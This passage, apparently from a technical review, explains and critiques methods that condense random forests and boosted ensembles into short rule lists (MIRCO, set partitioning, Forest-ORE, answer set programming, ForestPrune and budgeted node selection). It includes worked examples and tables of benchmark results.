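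The sum is 2.7 for k = 8 and about 7.5 for k = 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for broad rules. Young adds that, under widely held assumptions about computational complexity, no fast method can have an essentially better guarantee.

Typical results are much closer to the optimum. *A Surprisal-Based Greedy Heuristic for the Set Covering Problem* (Adamo, Ghiani and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 24 of the smaller standard test problems, the total cost of Chvátal's method was on average 12.65% above the best known. Those problems have costs from 1 to 100 and do not come from forests, so the figure may not apply to MIRCO. Birbil and colleagues tested MIRCO with the greedy method but did not compare its lists with optimal ones, so it is not known how much shorter or purer the lists could have been.

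### Voting and uncovered samples

MIRCO can also classify new samples. Let n_jk be the number of training samples of class k that rule j covers. The predicted class for a new sample x is the k with the largest value of

Σⱼ n_jk, summed over the chosen rules that cover x.

Birbil and colleagues call this majority voting, but rules that cover more training samples have more influence, whereas each tree in an ordinary forest has one vote. Suppose a new borrower satisfies two rules, one that covers eight defaulters and two repayers in the training data and another that covers five repayers. The totals are eight for default and seven for repayment, so the prediction is default, even though the second rule covers only repayers.

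The chosen rules can conflict in this way because the covering model requires at least one rule to cover each training sample but doesn't limit how many can.

A new sample may also satisfy none of the rules. The leaves of a single tree cover every possible sample, but MIRCO combines leaves from different trees, which can leave gaps. Suppose there are four borrowers, two with incomes of 20 and 25 who defaulted and two with incomes of 40 and 45 who repaid. One tree's random sample lacks the borrower with an income of 25, so the tree splits halfway between 20 and 40, at 30. Another tree's sample lacks the borrower with an income of 40, so it splits halfway between 25 and 45, at 35. The four leaf rules, "income ≤ 30", "income > 30", "income ≤ 35" and "income > 35", are all pure on the full data and have a cost of 1 each. "Income ≤ 30" and "income > 35" together cover all four borrowers at the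 minimum total cost of 2, but a new borrower with an income of 33 satisfies neither. "Income ≤ 35" and "income > 30" have the same total cost, and that borrower would satisfy both, with opposite predictions. The two lists that each come from a single tree also have a total cost of 2, so the objective doesn't favor them.

When no rule covers a sample, Birbil and colleagues fall back on the rules with the largest share of satisfied conditions. A borrower with an income of 33 and debts of 8 meets one of the two conditions in "if income ≤ 30 and debt > 5, the borrower defaults", a share of 50%. The fallback always gives an answer, but it treats an income of 33 and an income of 300 as equally far from the rule. It also favours long rules. A rule with ten conditions, one of them violated, has a share of 90%, while a two-condition rule that doesn't cover the sample has at most 50%. The rule used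 for the prediction is also a poor explanation, since the borrower doesn't satisfy it.

### Results on 15 data sets

Birbil and colleagues tested MIRCO on 15 classification data sets of 178 to 11,183 samples. They divided each data set into ten parts with similar class shares, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Within each training set, they used four-fold cross-validation to choose the maximum depth of the trees (5, 10 or 20) and their number (10, 50 or 100). The table gives the average accuracy of a single tree, the forest and MIRCO, starting with the data set where MIRCO's accuracy fell furthest below the forest's. The last column gives the share of test samples that no MIRCO rule covered. MIRCO's accuracy includes the fallback predictions for these samples.

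| Data set | Samples | Classes | Single tree | Forest | MIRCO | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 336 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 3% |
| glass | 214 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 9% |
| liver | 345 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 6% |
| wine | 178 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 4% |
| diabetes | 768 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5% |
| phoneme | 5,427 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 3% |
| ILDP | 583 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 6% |
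| tic-tac-toe | 958 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2% |
| banknote | 1,372 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| ionosphere | 351 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 2% |
| transfusion | 748 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1% |
| WDBC | 569 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1% |
| mammography | 11,183 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0% |
| oilspill | 937 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1% |
| seeds | 210 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2% |
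| Unweighted mean | | | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.851 | 3% |

Birbil and colleagues conclude that MIRCO's accuracy closely follows the forest's. It is within two percentage points of the forest on nine of the 15 data sets. However, a single tree is also that close on five of these nine, so there was little accuracy to lose. Where the forest is clearly more accurate than a single tree, MIRCO often loses that advantage. It scores the same as the single tree on the wine and phoneme data, and five points lower on ecoli. Averaged over all 15 data sets, MIRCO recovers only about an eighth of the difference between the single tree and the forest. It beats the single tree on six data sets, ties on five and loses on four.

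The two largest losses in accuracy are on the data sets with the most classes. The objective may explain this, because adding a rare class to a large rule barely raises the rule's impurity, whereas giving that class its own rule adds at least 1 to the objective. Two data sets are too few to confirm this, and a test set from the glass data has only about 21 samples, so a single prediction changes its accuracy by almost five points.

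Accuracy can also hide errors on rare classes. All three methods score at least 0.98 on mammography, where one class is much rarer than the other. Edali later evaluated forests on the same data using the macro-F1 score, which weights each class equally, and the forests scored only about 0.82.

The accuracies do not show how often the rules and the forest make the same prediction (the rules' fidelity), although Birbil and colleagues present MIRCO as a way to interpret the forest. On ecoli, the two accuracies differ by 12 percentage points, so the rules and the forest must disagree on at least 12% of the test samples. On ionosphere, the accuracies are 0.92 and 0.91, so fidelity could be anywhere between 83% and 99%. The covering model never uses the forest's predictions, so it gives no reason to expect fidelity near the top of that range.

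MIRCO's clearer advantage is its shorter rule lists. It needed fewer rules than a single decision tree on all but one of the data sets, at about the same average accuracy. Counting rules slightly overstates this advantage, because the leaves of a single tree share conditions and never overlap, while MIRCO's rules come from different trees and may overlap and share fewer conditions. The objective also ignores rule length, so with trees of depth 20 a rule may have up to 20 conditions without any penalty for its length.

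Birbil and colleagues also report that MIRCO's accuracy varied less than the single tree's on all but two data sets. To two decimal places, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the ten test sets was lower on eight data sets, equal on five and higher on two. These figures do not show whether MIRCO would choose similar rules from a slightly different training sample, which matters more than stable accuracy to somebody who wants to draw conclusions from the rules.

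On every dataset except glass, the rules left at most 6% of test samples uncovered. Birbil and colleagues infer that the rules cover a very high fraction of the feature space, the set of all possible combinations of the variables' values. The test does not show this, because the test samples come from the same source as the training samples and so mostly fall in the same regions. If a bank started lending to a new kind of customer, the rules could leave many more applicants uncovered.

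### Numerical outcomes and boosted ensembles

MIRCO can handle numerical outcomes if the mean squared error within each leaf replaces the impurity. Birbil and colleagues point out that squared errors have no upper limit, so they can far exceed the 1 in the cost. If house prices are in thousands of dollars, a leaf might have a mean squared error of 400, and the number of rules would hardly affect the total. Dividing the errors by a constant fixes this, but someone has to choose the constant. They also note that regression trees tend to have many leaves, so even the selected list of rules may be too long to read.

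Edali's tests, again with exactly one rule covering each training sample, are relevant to both difficulties. Dividing each rule's error by the largest error in the pool put all the costs between 1 and 2. Across five data sets, the lists then had between 9 and 38 rules on average, chosen from forests with about 5,000 to 6,000, but they were considerably less accurate than the forests. On the Boston house values, the typical error (root mean squared error) rose from 3.27 for the forest to 4.73 for 25 rules, and on data about aircraft wing noise it rose from 4.16 to 6.67.

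Many boosting algorithms give their trees unequal weights, which MIRCO ignores, so Birbil and colleagues say it would need adjusting before it could interpret such an ensemble. In gradient boosting, a leaf's prediction is a correction to the sum of the earlier trees' predictions. MIRCO would discard that correction and label the leaf with the most common class among its training samples. The selected rules might still classify well, but a leaf that slightly lowers the predicted risk of default could be listed as a rule that predicts default.

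## Controlling overlap between rules: set partitioning and Forest-ORE

MIRCO does not limit how many rules can cover one sample. To explain why it refused a loan, a bank may therefore have to cite several rules, including some that predict repayment. Readers also cannot judge a rule in isolation. A rule that is right about 90% of its samples may still be outvoted on some of them, and deleting it can change predictions for samples that other rules also cover. Haddouchi and Berrado add that overlap makes the rules harder to understand as a whole, because the groups they describe are not distinct. Bonasera and Carrizosa forbid overlap on the training data, while Haddouchi and Berrado's Forest-ORE allows a limited amount.

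### Exactly one rule for every training sample

Changing "at least one rule" to "exactly one rule" turns the covering problem into a set partitioning problem. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, R2 and R5 satisfied the covering constraints, but both rules cover Ben. R2 and R6 both cover Ana, and R5 and R6 both cover Cleo. R2 and R3, which come from the same tree, are the only pair that covers each borrower exactly once.

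Bonasera and Carrizosa give each rule j a loss Lⱼ and a stability score Sⱼ, and solve:

- maximise λ Σⱼ Sⱼzⱼ − (1 − λ) Σⱼ Lⱼzⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ zⱼ = 1 for every training sample, where the sum runs over the rules that cover it,
- Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ ℓ, the largest number of rules allowed,
- with every zⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

Node Harvest has the same equality constraint but accepts fractional weights, so several of its nodes can share a sample.

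In classification, a rule's loss is the number of training samples it misclassifies. Since exactly one chosen rule covers each sample, the losses of the chosen rules add up to the total number of training errors. This would not hold for overlapping rules, which vote on the prediction, because a rule's mistake may be outvoted. In regression, the loss is the mean squared error among the samples a rule covers. These means do not add up to the total error, since a rule that covers five samples counts as much as one that covers 500. Bonasera and Carrizosa calculate all losses before the optimisation starts, so users can substitute another measure, even a non-linear one, without complicating the form of the integer program.

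The stability score measures how often a rule's tests recur in the forest. It is the sum, over all other rules, of twice the number of tests the two rules share divided by the sum of their test counts. The direction of a test doesn't matter. If the pool consisted of R1 to R6, R1 would score 1 for R2, which has the same two tests, and 0.5 each for R3, R4 and R5, which share one test with it, for a total of 2.5. R5 would score 2.0. R6 would score 0 because thresholds must match exactly, and "income ≤ 45" is a different test from "income ≤ 30". Bonasera and Carrizosa expect rules with common tests to be less sensitive to changes in the data. The score is only a proxy for this stability, since it comes from a single forest.

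The model caps the number of rules at ℓ but doesn't penalise extra rules within that cap, and its objective can even favour longer lists. For example, if loss and stability both range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.5, a rule with a stability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.1 adds 0.35 to the total, so two such rules score higher than one. In MIRCO, however, every extra rule worsens the objective by at least 1.

### Keeping the problem small

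The integer program needs one variable per rule, so Bonasera and Carrizosa limit the number of rules. In their regression tests, they grew 500 trees of depth 3, which together have at most 4,000 leaves. They then discarded rules that covered less than a minimum share of the training samples, which they set between 0.1% and 1% by cross-validation.

Users who have no particular cap on the number of rules in mind can choose one using held-out samples. The solver first finds the smallest and largest numbers of rules that can partition the training samples. It then solves the full problem for every cap in between, and the user keeps the list with the lowest loss on the held-out samples. If finding the smallest number takes too long, the number of leaves in the smallest tree is a good substitute, because the leaves of any one tree already partition the samples.

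With this pool, a regression run took a median of about seven minutes, and the solver accounted for only about 5% of that. Most of the rest went into preparation, which includes comparing every pair of rules to calculate stability. Deeper trees can make the optimisation slow. In Edali's earlier set partitioning tests, where trees could have up to 50 leaves, the forests for a liver data set with only 345 samples had about 5,000 rules. Minimising the rules' error rates alone took four seconds on average. Adding 1 to the objective for each selected rule, to get shorter lists, raised this to 990 seconds, and some runs reached the 20-minute limit.

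### Gaps and overlaps on new data

The constraints apply only to training samples, so rules from different trees can still leave gaps or overlap on new data, as MIRCO's can. Edali gives an example with two variables, x and y, and two classes, A and B. The solver chose three rules:

- if x ≤ 2.125, class B
- if x > 2 and y > 2.625, class A
- if x > 2.25 and y ≤ 2.5, class B

Every training sample satisfied exactly one of these rules. But a new sample with x = 2.1 and y = 3 satisfies the first two, which make different predictions, and one with x = 2.2 and y = 2 satisfies none. In Edali's classification tests with the shorter lists, the share of new samples that satisfied no rule ranged from almost zero on the mammography data to 10% on the liver data.

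When a new sample satisfies several rules, Bonasera and Carrizosa apply the one that covers the most training samples. When it satisfies none, they predict the average outcome or the most common class. They also suggest using the ensemble's prediction for such samples, which makes sense if the rules serve only to explain the ensemble.

The guarantee extends to all new data if the chosen rules form a complete tree. Both lists that Bonasera and Carrizosa show, of four and eight rules, form complete trees, and this is probably common. Leaves from two trees with slightly different thresholds fit together only if no training sample lies between the thresholds, and with thousands of samples, one usually does. The equality constraints then rule out most selections other than whole trees and combinations of leaves from trees that share exact splits. The average list in the regression tests had 8.44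 rules, close to the eight leaves of a full tree of depth 3. Since the average exceeds eight, at least some lists must have mixed leaves from different trees. Exact partitioning therefore produces rules that are as clear as a single tree, but partly by choosing something very close to one of the forest's own trees.

### Measuring structural fidelity

Bonasera and Carrizosa measure structural fidelity by the percentage of a forest's trees that a rule list path-represents and the percentage that it node-represents. A rule list path-represents a tree if it contains at least one complete path from the tree's root to a leaf, and node-represents a tree if it contains at least one of the tree's conditions. The rule "if income ≤ 30 and debt ≤ 5, the borrower repays" path-represents the borrower tree, while a rule with the conditions "income ≤ 30" and "age ≤ 40" only node-represents it. Node representation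 is easy to achieve because one shared condition is enough, but path representation is hard because every threshold along the path must match.

They compared their method with RuleFit, SIRUS and Node Harvest on 22 regression data sets and 14 two-class data sets. The regression tests allowed at most 15 rules, and the two-class tests used forests of depth 2 and allowed at most four rules. They left out FIRE because it has no fixed limit on the number of rules. They repeated the test on each data set with 30 random seeds, and the table gives averages across data sets. Errors are measured on a standardised outcome, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

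| | Set partitioning | RuleFit | SIRUS | Node Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression** | | | | |
| Mean squared error | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Number of rules | 8.4 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Node-represented trees | 73% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| Path-represented trees | 6.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean squared difference from forest | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.092 | 0.065 |
| **Classification** | | | | |
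| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Number of rules | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Node-represented trees | 36% | 18% | 6% | 11% |
| Path-represented trees | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Agreement with forest | 89% | 90% | 95% | 82% |

Set partitioning predicts about as well as RuleFit and SIRUS. In regression, the methods did not differ significantly in a Friedman test, which compares their ranks across data sets (p ≈ 0.08). Bonasera and Carrizosa report that set partitioning was significantly better than Node Harvest in a pairwise test, but statisticians normally run pairwise tests only after the overall test is significant, so this result is weak. In classification, the overall difference was significant, but only because Node Harvest did badly with so few nodes.

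The results vary widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. On stock prices, the error was 0.09 with set partitioning and 0.24 with SIRUS. On a small set of crime data, it was 0.46 with set partitioning and 0.33 with RuleFit.

The method leads most clearly in structural fidelity, but the comparison favours it because its objective rewards rules that share tests with the rest of the forest, which is very nearly what both measures count. SIRUS restricts its splits to a few quantiles of each variable, so its thresholds may rarely match an ordinary forest's exactly, even when its rules are almost the same. RuleFit led in regression and SIRUS in classification on a measure that Bonasera and Carrizosa did not design, the overlap between the variables in the rules and the forest's most important 5% of variables.

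Higher structural fidelity also did not mean higher prediction fidelity. In classification, the SIRUS rules represented the fewest trees, as measured by shared conditions, but agreed with the forest most often, on 95% of new samples. This may be partly because each SIRUS rule also makes a prediction for the samples that do not satisfy it, so four rules contain eight predictions.

### Rules about time series

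The optimisation model needs only the coverage table, so the rules can use any condition that a tree can test. Bonasera and Carrizosa apply this to time series, such as heartbeats or daily electricity use. Their conditions test the distance between a series and a shapelet, a short subsequence that helps to tell the classes apart. This is the smallest distance between the shapelet and any stretch of the series of the same length. For example, the distance from the shapelet 5, 6 to the series 1, 2, 5, 6, 2 is 0, because the series contains the shapelet exactly. In the series 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, the closest stretch is 4, 4, so the distance is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. A rule might then be "if the distance to this shapelet is at most 1, the series belongs to class A".

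One example uses electrocardiograms of a 67-year-old man to tell on which of two dates a heartbeat was recorded. Two rules based on a single shapelet classified 99% of the test samples correctly. Plotting the shapelet shows that the timing of two peaks separates the dates.

Across 27 time-series data sets, the lists averaged six rules and an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the shapelet forest they came from. The forest was more accurate on 26 of the 27. The gap was small on the electricity data (0.93 against 0.94) but large on a six-class data set of hand-drawn symbols (0.61 against 0.92). These are the only tests in which Bonasera and Carrizosa report the forest's own accuracy, so they give the best indication of how much accuracy would be lost by replacing it. Extracting the rules took a median of 17 minutes, while training the forest took less than 30 seconds.

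### Forest-ORE: a limit on overlap

Forest-ORE (ORE stands for "optimal rule ensemble") has four stages. It applies to classification with categorical variables, so Haddouchi and Berrado first divide numerical variables into ranges.

1. Extract all the leaf rules from a random forest.
2. Remove weak rules. By default, a rule must be right about at least 51% of the samples it covers, use no more than six variables, and cover enough samples to equal 2.5% of its class. Among rules that are at least 95% similar, only the best one stays.
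3. Solve a mixed-integer program to choose the final set.
4. Search the removed and unchosen rules for any that add information about the chosen ones.

In the third stage, the objective adds up a cost for every chosen rule:

minimise Σⱼ zⱼ (1 + (1 − confidenceⱼ) + (1 − shareⱼ) + 0.1vⱼ + 0.05uⱼ).

Here shareⱼ is the fraction of training samples that the rule covers, and vⱼ and uⱼ are the numbers of variables and categories it uses, each scaled to between 0 and 1. For a rule with a confidence of 0.95 that covers a quarter of the samples, the terms other than length sum to 1 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.80. The weights on length are small, so length matters mostly when choosing between rules of similar quality.

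Overlap, accuracy and total coverage enter as constraints. In the tests, Haddouchi and Berrado used these limits:

- No sample may satisfy more than three chosen rules.
- At most half of the covered samples may satisfy two or more.
- The rules must cover at least 97.5% of the training samples.
- On the covered samples, the rules' vote may have an error rate at most one percentage point above the forest's.

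The last constraint prevents the solver from replacing two precise rules with one broad, mixed rule, as happened in MIRCO's three-sample example. But it takes extra machinery, because the errors of overlapping rules do not simply add up. Let Pᵢ be the number of chosen rules that are right about sample i minus the number that are wrong, and let eᵢ be a 0/1 variable that marks an error. The model requires

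Pᵢ ≥ 1 − 4eᵢ.

If eᵢ is 0, the rules that classify the sample correctly must outnumber those that classify it incorrectly. If eᵢ is 1, the requirement becomes Pᵢ ≥ −3, which always holds because at most three rules cover the sample. Limiting the sum of the eᵢ therefore limits the number of errors. Two more variables per sample record whether any rule covers it and whether several do, so the model grows with the number of samples as well as the number of rules.

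Removing weak rules beforehand keeps this manageable. On 20 data sets, it reduced the average pool from 1,978 rules to 445 and the total time from about six minutes to 78 seconds. Average accuracy fell only from 0.862 to 0.859.

### The rules Forest-ORE restores

A short list of rules omits patterns that would not improve its predictions, even if they matter to a reader. Haddouchi and Berrado cite a 2015 case from Caruana and colleagues, where a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but the model did not include that treatment.

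For each chosen rule, the fourth stage therefore looks for other rules that apply almost only to the samples it covers but use a different set of variables. For each new set of variables, it keeps the rule that covers the most of these samples. The added rules are meant for the reader, and only the rules from the third stage voted in the tests.

Haddouchi and Berrado illustrate this with 840 artificial samples. Two variables, A and B, completely determine the class, and a third, C, depends on them but does not affect the class. Including C lowered the forest's average accuracy from 100% to 90%. Forest-ORE selected four non-overlapping rules that used only A and B and classified every test sample correctly. For each rule, the fourth stage then added a version with an extra condition on C, which covered about three quarters of the rule's samples. These versions show how C is distributed in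 each group, although C plays no part in the prediction. They also bring back some of the overlap that the selection removed.

### Forest-ORE on 36 data sets

For the main tests, Haddouchi and Berrado used forests of 100 trees on 36 data sets, with ten random splits into training and test samples. Forest-ORE selected an average of 3.8 rules per class, with about 3.3 variables each, and these covered 95% of the test samples. Its predictions agreed with the forest's on 93% of all test samples. On the covered samples, agreement was 97% where the forest was right and 80% where it was wrong. The 80% figure matters more to an auditor who wants to understand the forest's mistakes. On the 5% of samples that no rule covered, Forest-ORE fell back on a default class and agreed with the forest only 55% of the time.

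STEL, an older method that extracts an ordered list from a forest, used fewer rules but covered only 82% of the samples and agreed with the forest on 91%.

When all samples were counted, the forest was significantly more accurate than Forest-ORE, both on the 19 two-class data sets and the 17 with more classes. Haddouchi and Berrado conclude that Forest-ORE outperforms the forest on covered samples, but this comparison gives Forest-ORE an advantage, because a method that leaves difficult samples to a default class excludes them from its score, while the forest has to predict all of them.

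Forest-ORE compares less well with a conventional single tree, which covers every sample without overlap and needed fewer rules per class (3.2 against 4.4 with two classes, and 1.8 against 3.3 with more). Haddouchi and Berrado rate the tree as having the best balance of coverage and complexity. The wins and ties they report imply that Forest-ORE's accuracy on all samples did not differ significantly from the tree's in either group. Forest-ORE's advantage over a single tree is therefore that its rules come from the forest, which matters mainly to people who want to explain a forest.

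### Preferences written as logical rules

Users can choose other measures of loss and stability in Bonasera and Carrizosa's model, and can adjust weights and limits in Forest-ORE. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) lets users write the constraints and objectives themselves, using answer set programming. The user describes the facts of a problem and the conditions on a solution as logical statements, and a general-purpose solver searches for solutions that meet them. Here the facts are the ensemble's rules, with their length, accuracy and coverage. A user might ask for between one and five rules per class, exclude any rule that covers less than 5% of the samples, and limit the whole set to 30 conditions. The user can also exclude a rule if another is better on accuracy or coverage and no worse on the other measure.

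Changing the goal takes only a few lines of code. When Takemura and Inoue replaced accuracy with precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) for a boosted ensemble on census data, the rules' precision rose from 30% to 90% of the ensemble's. But on German credit data, it fell from 72% to 60% of the ensemble's.

The rule sets were very short across 14 data sets. For the boosted ensembles, the set contained a single rule every time on nine data sets, and samples that did not satisfy the rule received the most common class. This kept about 87% of the ensemble's accuracy on average, with a prediction fidelity of 82%. RuleFit matched the accuracy of its own forests and had a fidelity of 95%, but it often needed hundreds of terms. The number of possible rule sets grows exponentially with the size of the rule pool, so Takemura and Inoue recommend strict filters and a low limit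 on the number of rules.

Takemura and Inoue also include an objective that minimises overlap, which they define as the number of conditions that two rules share. This is almost the opposite of Bonasera and Carrizosa's stability score, which rewards shared tests, and it doesn't measure whether rules cover the same samples. R2 shares no conditions with R3 or R6, but R2 and R3 never apply to the same borrower, while R2 and R6 both apply to Ana. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge another limitation. They count overlap only between rules that predict the same class, so rules that contradict each other about a sample incur no penalty.

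## Limiting both the number and the length of rules

Forest-ORE slightly penalises long rules but, like FIRE and MIRCO, cannot shorten them. Liu and colleagues (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2026) use the solver to set the number of rules and the length of each at the same time.

### ForestPrune: cutting layers off whole trees

An earlier method, *ForestPrune* (Liu and Mazumder, 2022), shortens trees rather than rules. It removes layers from the bottom of the trees and chooses a separate depth for each tree. Liu and Mazumder write a tree's prediction as a sum of steps. Suppose the houses at the root sold for 200 on average (in thousands of dollars), those in the next node on the path for 240, and those in the leaf for 265. The prediction for a house in that leaf is then 200 + 40 + 25. Cutting off the bottom layer removes the last step and leaves a prediction of 240.

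The objective adds the ensemble's squared error to a penalty on the layers or nodes that remain. A tree of depth d has only d + 1 versions, from untouched to removed. The solver holds the other trees fixed while it tries every version of one tree, then moves on to the next.

Liu and Mazumder pruned random forests of 500 trees of depth 20 on 25 regression data sets. At their strictest setting, the forests became 10 to 20 times smaller, and their test error rose by 1% to 5%. A standard method that prunes each tree separately had a median error 78% higher at the same size. In a case study on census response rates, the full forest had a typical error of 7.54 percentage points. Ten pruned trees had an error of 8.47 and used 14 of the 295 variables, while a single tree had an error of 10.6.

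However, a layer extends across the whole tree. To keep one useful rule with three conditions, ForestPrune must also keep up to seven other leaves at the same depth of the tree.

### Any node can end a rule

Liu and colleagues cut each path separately. Every node in the ensemble is a candidate, and choosing a node creates a rule from the conditions between the root and that node. For each node j, zⱼ is 1 if the solver chooses it, and wⱼ is the weight of its rule. As in Node Harvest, μⱼ is the average outcome of the training samples in the node, and rⱼ(x) is 1 for the samples that the rule covers. The model, which applies to numerical outcomes, is:

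- minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼrⱼ(xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ²
- subject to Σₖ zₖ ≤ dⱼ(1 − zⱼ) for every node j, where the sum runs over the dⱼ nodes below j in the same tree,
- Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ ≤ K,
- (1 − zⱼ)wⱼ = 0 for every node j,
- with every zⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

The first constraint prevents the solver from choosing a node together with any node below it. In the borrower tree, R1 and R2 are below the node "income ≤ 30". If the solver chooses this node, the right-hand side is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so it cannot choose R1 or R2. Otherwise, the right-hand side is 2, and it can choose either rule or both. The constraint also excludes some sensible pairs. RuleFit can take a general rule about low incomes and a correction for borrowers who also have large debts from the same tree, but under this constraint the correction would have to come from another tree.

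The second constraint is the budget. Each rule uses an amount aⱼ, and the total cannot exceed K. The third constraint forces the weight of every rejected rule to zero.

The second term in the objective is a ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights. Liu and colleagues include it mainly to make the problem easier to solve, since the budget already removes rules. It also shrinks the weights, especially those of rules that cover few samples. With the recommended default of γ = 0.02, a lone rule with μⱼ = 1 that covers n samples gets n/(n + 50) of its unpenalised weight, which is half for 50 samples and 99% for 5,000. On data about social mobility, too strong a penalty made the predictions much worse, so Liu and colleagues advise testing several values of γ on held-out data.

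### Three ways to spend the budget

The user decides what counts towards K by setting aⱼ:

- Per rule: every rule costs 1.
- Per condition: a rule costs as much as its depth in the tree.
- Per variable: a rule costs the number of different variables it uses.

The rule "if income > 30, income ≤ 45 and age ≤ 30" counts as 1 toward a budget on rules, 3 toward a budget on conditions and 2 toward a budget on variables, because income appears twice. A budget of 6 therefore allows six such rules if it counts rules, two if it counts conditions and three if it counts variables. The budget on variables counts a variable again in each new rule, so it limits the number of distinct variables in the whole list only indirectly.

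Under the per-rule budget, a rule with seven conditions counts the same as a rule with one. Short rules can still be chosen over longer ones because they usually cover more samples and so reduce the total error with smaller corrections.

Liu and colleagues compared the three budgets on wind-speed data, using 500 trees of depth 5. Accuracy was similar for lists with the same number of rules, but the per-condition budget produced shorter rules and the per-variable budget used fewer variables. On other data sets, no single budget was always the most accurate, and the differences in accuracy were fairly small.

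The differences were larger in simulations where the true relationship was simple and the trees were much too deep. In one, the outcome followed a four-leaf tree plus noise, and Liu and colleagues grew 250 trees of depth 10. Four-rule lists chosen with the per-condition and per-variable budgets predicted clearly better than those chosen with the per-rule budget. The reason is probably overfitting, because deep trees contain many long rules, and some of them fit noise in the training data by chance. Long rules use up more of a per-condition budget, so fewer of them can be chosen.

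### Solving the problem exactly

If we already knew which rules were in the list, finding their weights would be a regression with a ridge penalty, which has an explicit solution. Liu and colleagues substitute this solution into the objective, so that the weights disappear:

q(z) = ½ yᵀ(I + γ Σⱼ zⱼMⱼMⱼᵀ)⁻¹y.

Here y is the column of outcomes, I is the identity matrix, and Mⱼ is rule j's column of the coverage table multiplied by μⱼ. For any choice of rules, q(z) equals the original objective at the best possible weights. Optimizing q(z) instead halves the number of variables, and the remaining ones are all 0/1.

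The formula for q also works for fractional values of z, and Liu and colleagues prove that q is convex. A flat surface that touches a convex function at one point never rises above it anywhere else. The solver uses such surfaces, called cutting planes, as lower bounds. It starts from any permitted selection of rules and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate q and its slopes at the current selection, and add the resulting cutting plane to those from earlier rounds.
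2. Find the permitted selection at which the highest of the cutting planes is as low as possible. This is an integer program with a linear objective, and its optimal value is a lower bound on q for every permitted selection.
3. If q at the new selection equals this bound, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

The slope for rule j is −(γ/2)(Mⱼᵀe)², where e contains the current rules' prediction errors. A rule therefore looks promising if the current predictions for the samples it covers are mostly too low or mostly too high.

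In an invented example, rule A covers four houses that each sold for 10 above the typical price, rule B covers one house that sold for 30 above, and rule C covers one that sold for 10 above. The budget allows one rule, and γ and every μⱼ are 1. The solver starts with an empty list, for which q is half the sum of the squared errors, or 700. The table shows the lower bound for each possible list after each round.

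| | No rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound after a cut at the empty list | 700 | −100 | 250 | 650 |
| Bound after a second cut, at A | 700 | 540 | 250 | 650 |
| Bound after a third cut, at B | 700 | 540 | 475 | 650 |
| True value of q | 700 | 540 | 475 | 675 |

After the first cut, A has the lowest bound, so the solver tries it and finds that its true q is 540. B now has the lowest bound, and its true value is 475. After the third cut, B still has the lowest bound, and this bound equals its true value, so no other list can be better and the solver stops. It never calculated q for rule C, because the bound of 650 was enough to exclude it.

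The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many selections and the solver cannot return to one that isn't optimal. It also gives useful information if interrupted. After the second cut, for example, the best list found so far has a value of 540 and the bound is 250, so the optimum lies between them.

Liu and colleagues timed the solver on lists of 20 rules. The table compares the solver with their faster approximate method, which produces a series of lists with up to 20 rules.

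| Trees and depth | Nodes | Samples | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of depth 3 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.69 seconds | 1.38 seconds |
| 500 of depth 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 14.2 seconds | 7.84 seconds |
| 100 of depth 3 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 6 min 39 s | 2.30 seconds |
| 500 of depth 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 58 min 30 s | 8.28 seconds |

Two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, failed to find the optimum within three hours even on the smallest problem when given the original model, which includes both the weights and the 0/1 choices. The exact method also uses a standard solver in step 2, so its advantage comes from removing the weights and adding the cuts.

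The exact method's running time depends more on the number of samples than on the number of nodes. With 1,500 nodes, ten times as many samples made it more than 200 times slower. With 1,000 samples, almost seven times as many nodes made it only about eight times slower.

### Working through one tree at a time

A user rarely knows in advance how many rules to ask for. Liu and colleagues recommend solving the problem for many list sizes and comparing their accuracy. On the wind data, accuracy on new samples rose steeply up to 16 rules and then hardly improved. Solving for many sizes with the exact method could take hours, so they also developed an approximate method.

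This method replaces the budget with a penalty, λ Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ, added to the objective, and goes through the trees in turn. For each tree, it subtracts the predictions of the other trees' rules from the outcomes and chooses the nodes and weights that best fit what remains. This smaller problem includes only one tree's nodes, at most 255 at depth 7, and the method solves it exactly with cutting planes. It stops when another pass through the trees no longer improves the objective.

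Three shortcuts make the method fast. When it returns to a tree, it updates the old cutting planes for the new errors instead of starting again. It spends most of its time on trees that already have a rule in the list. When λ changes, it starts from the previous solution. With these shortcuts, it computed solutions for 50 values of λ in about five minutes on 15,000 samples and 500 trees of depth 7, which had 100,000 nodes in total. Without them, it took more than three hours on only 5,000 samples and 10,000 nodes.

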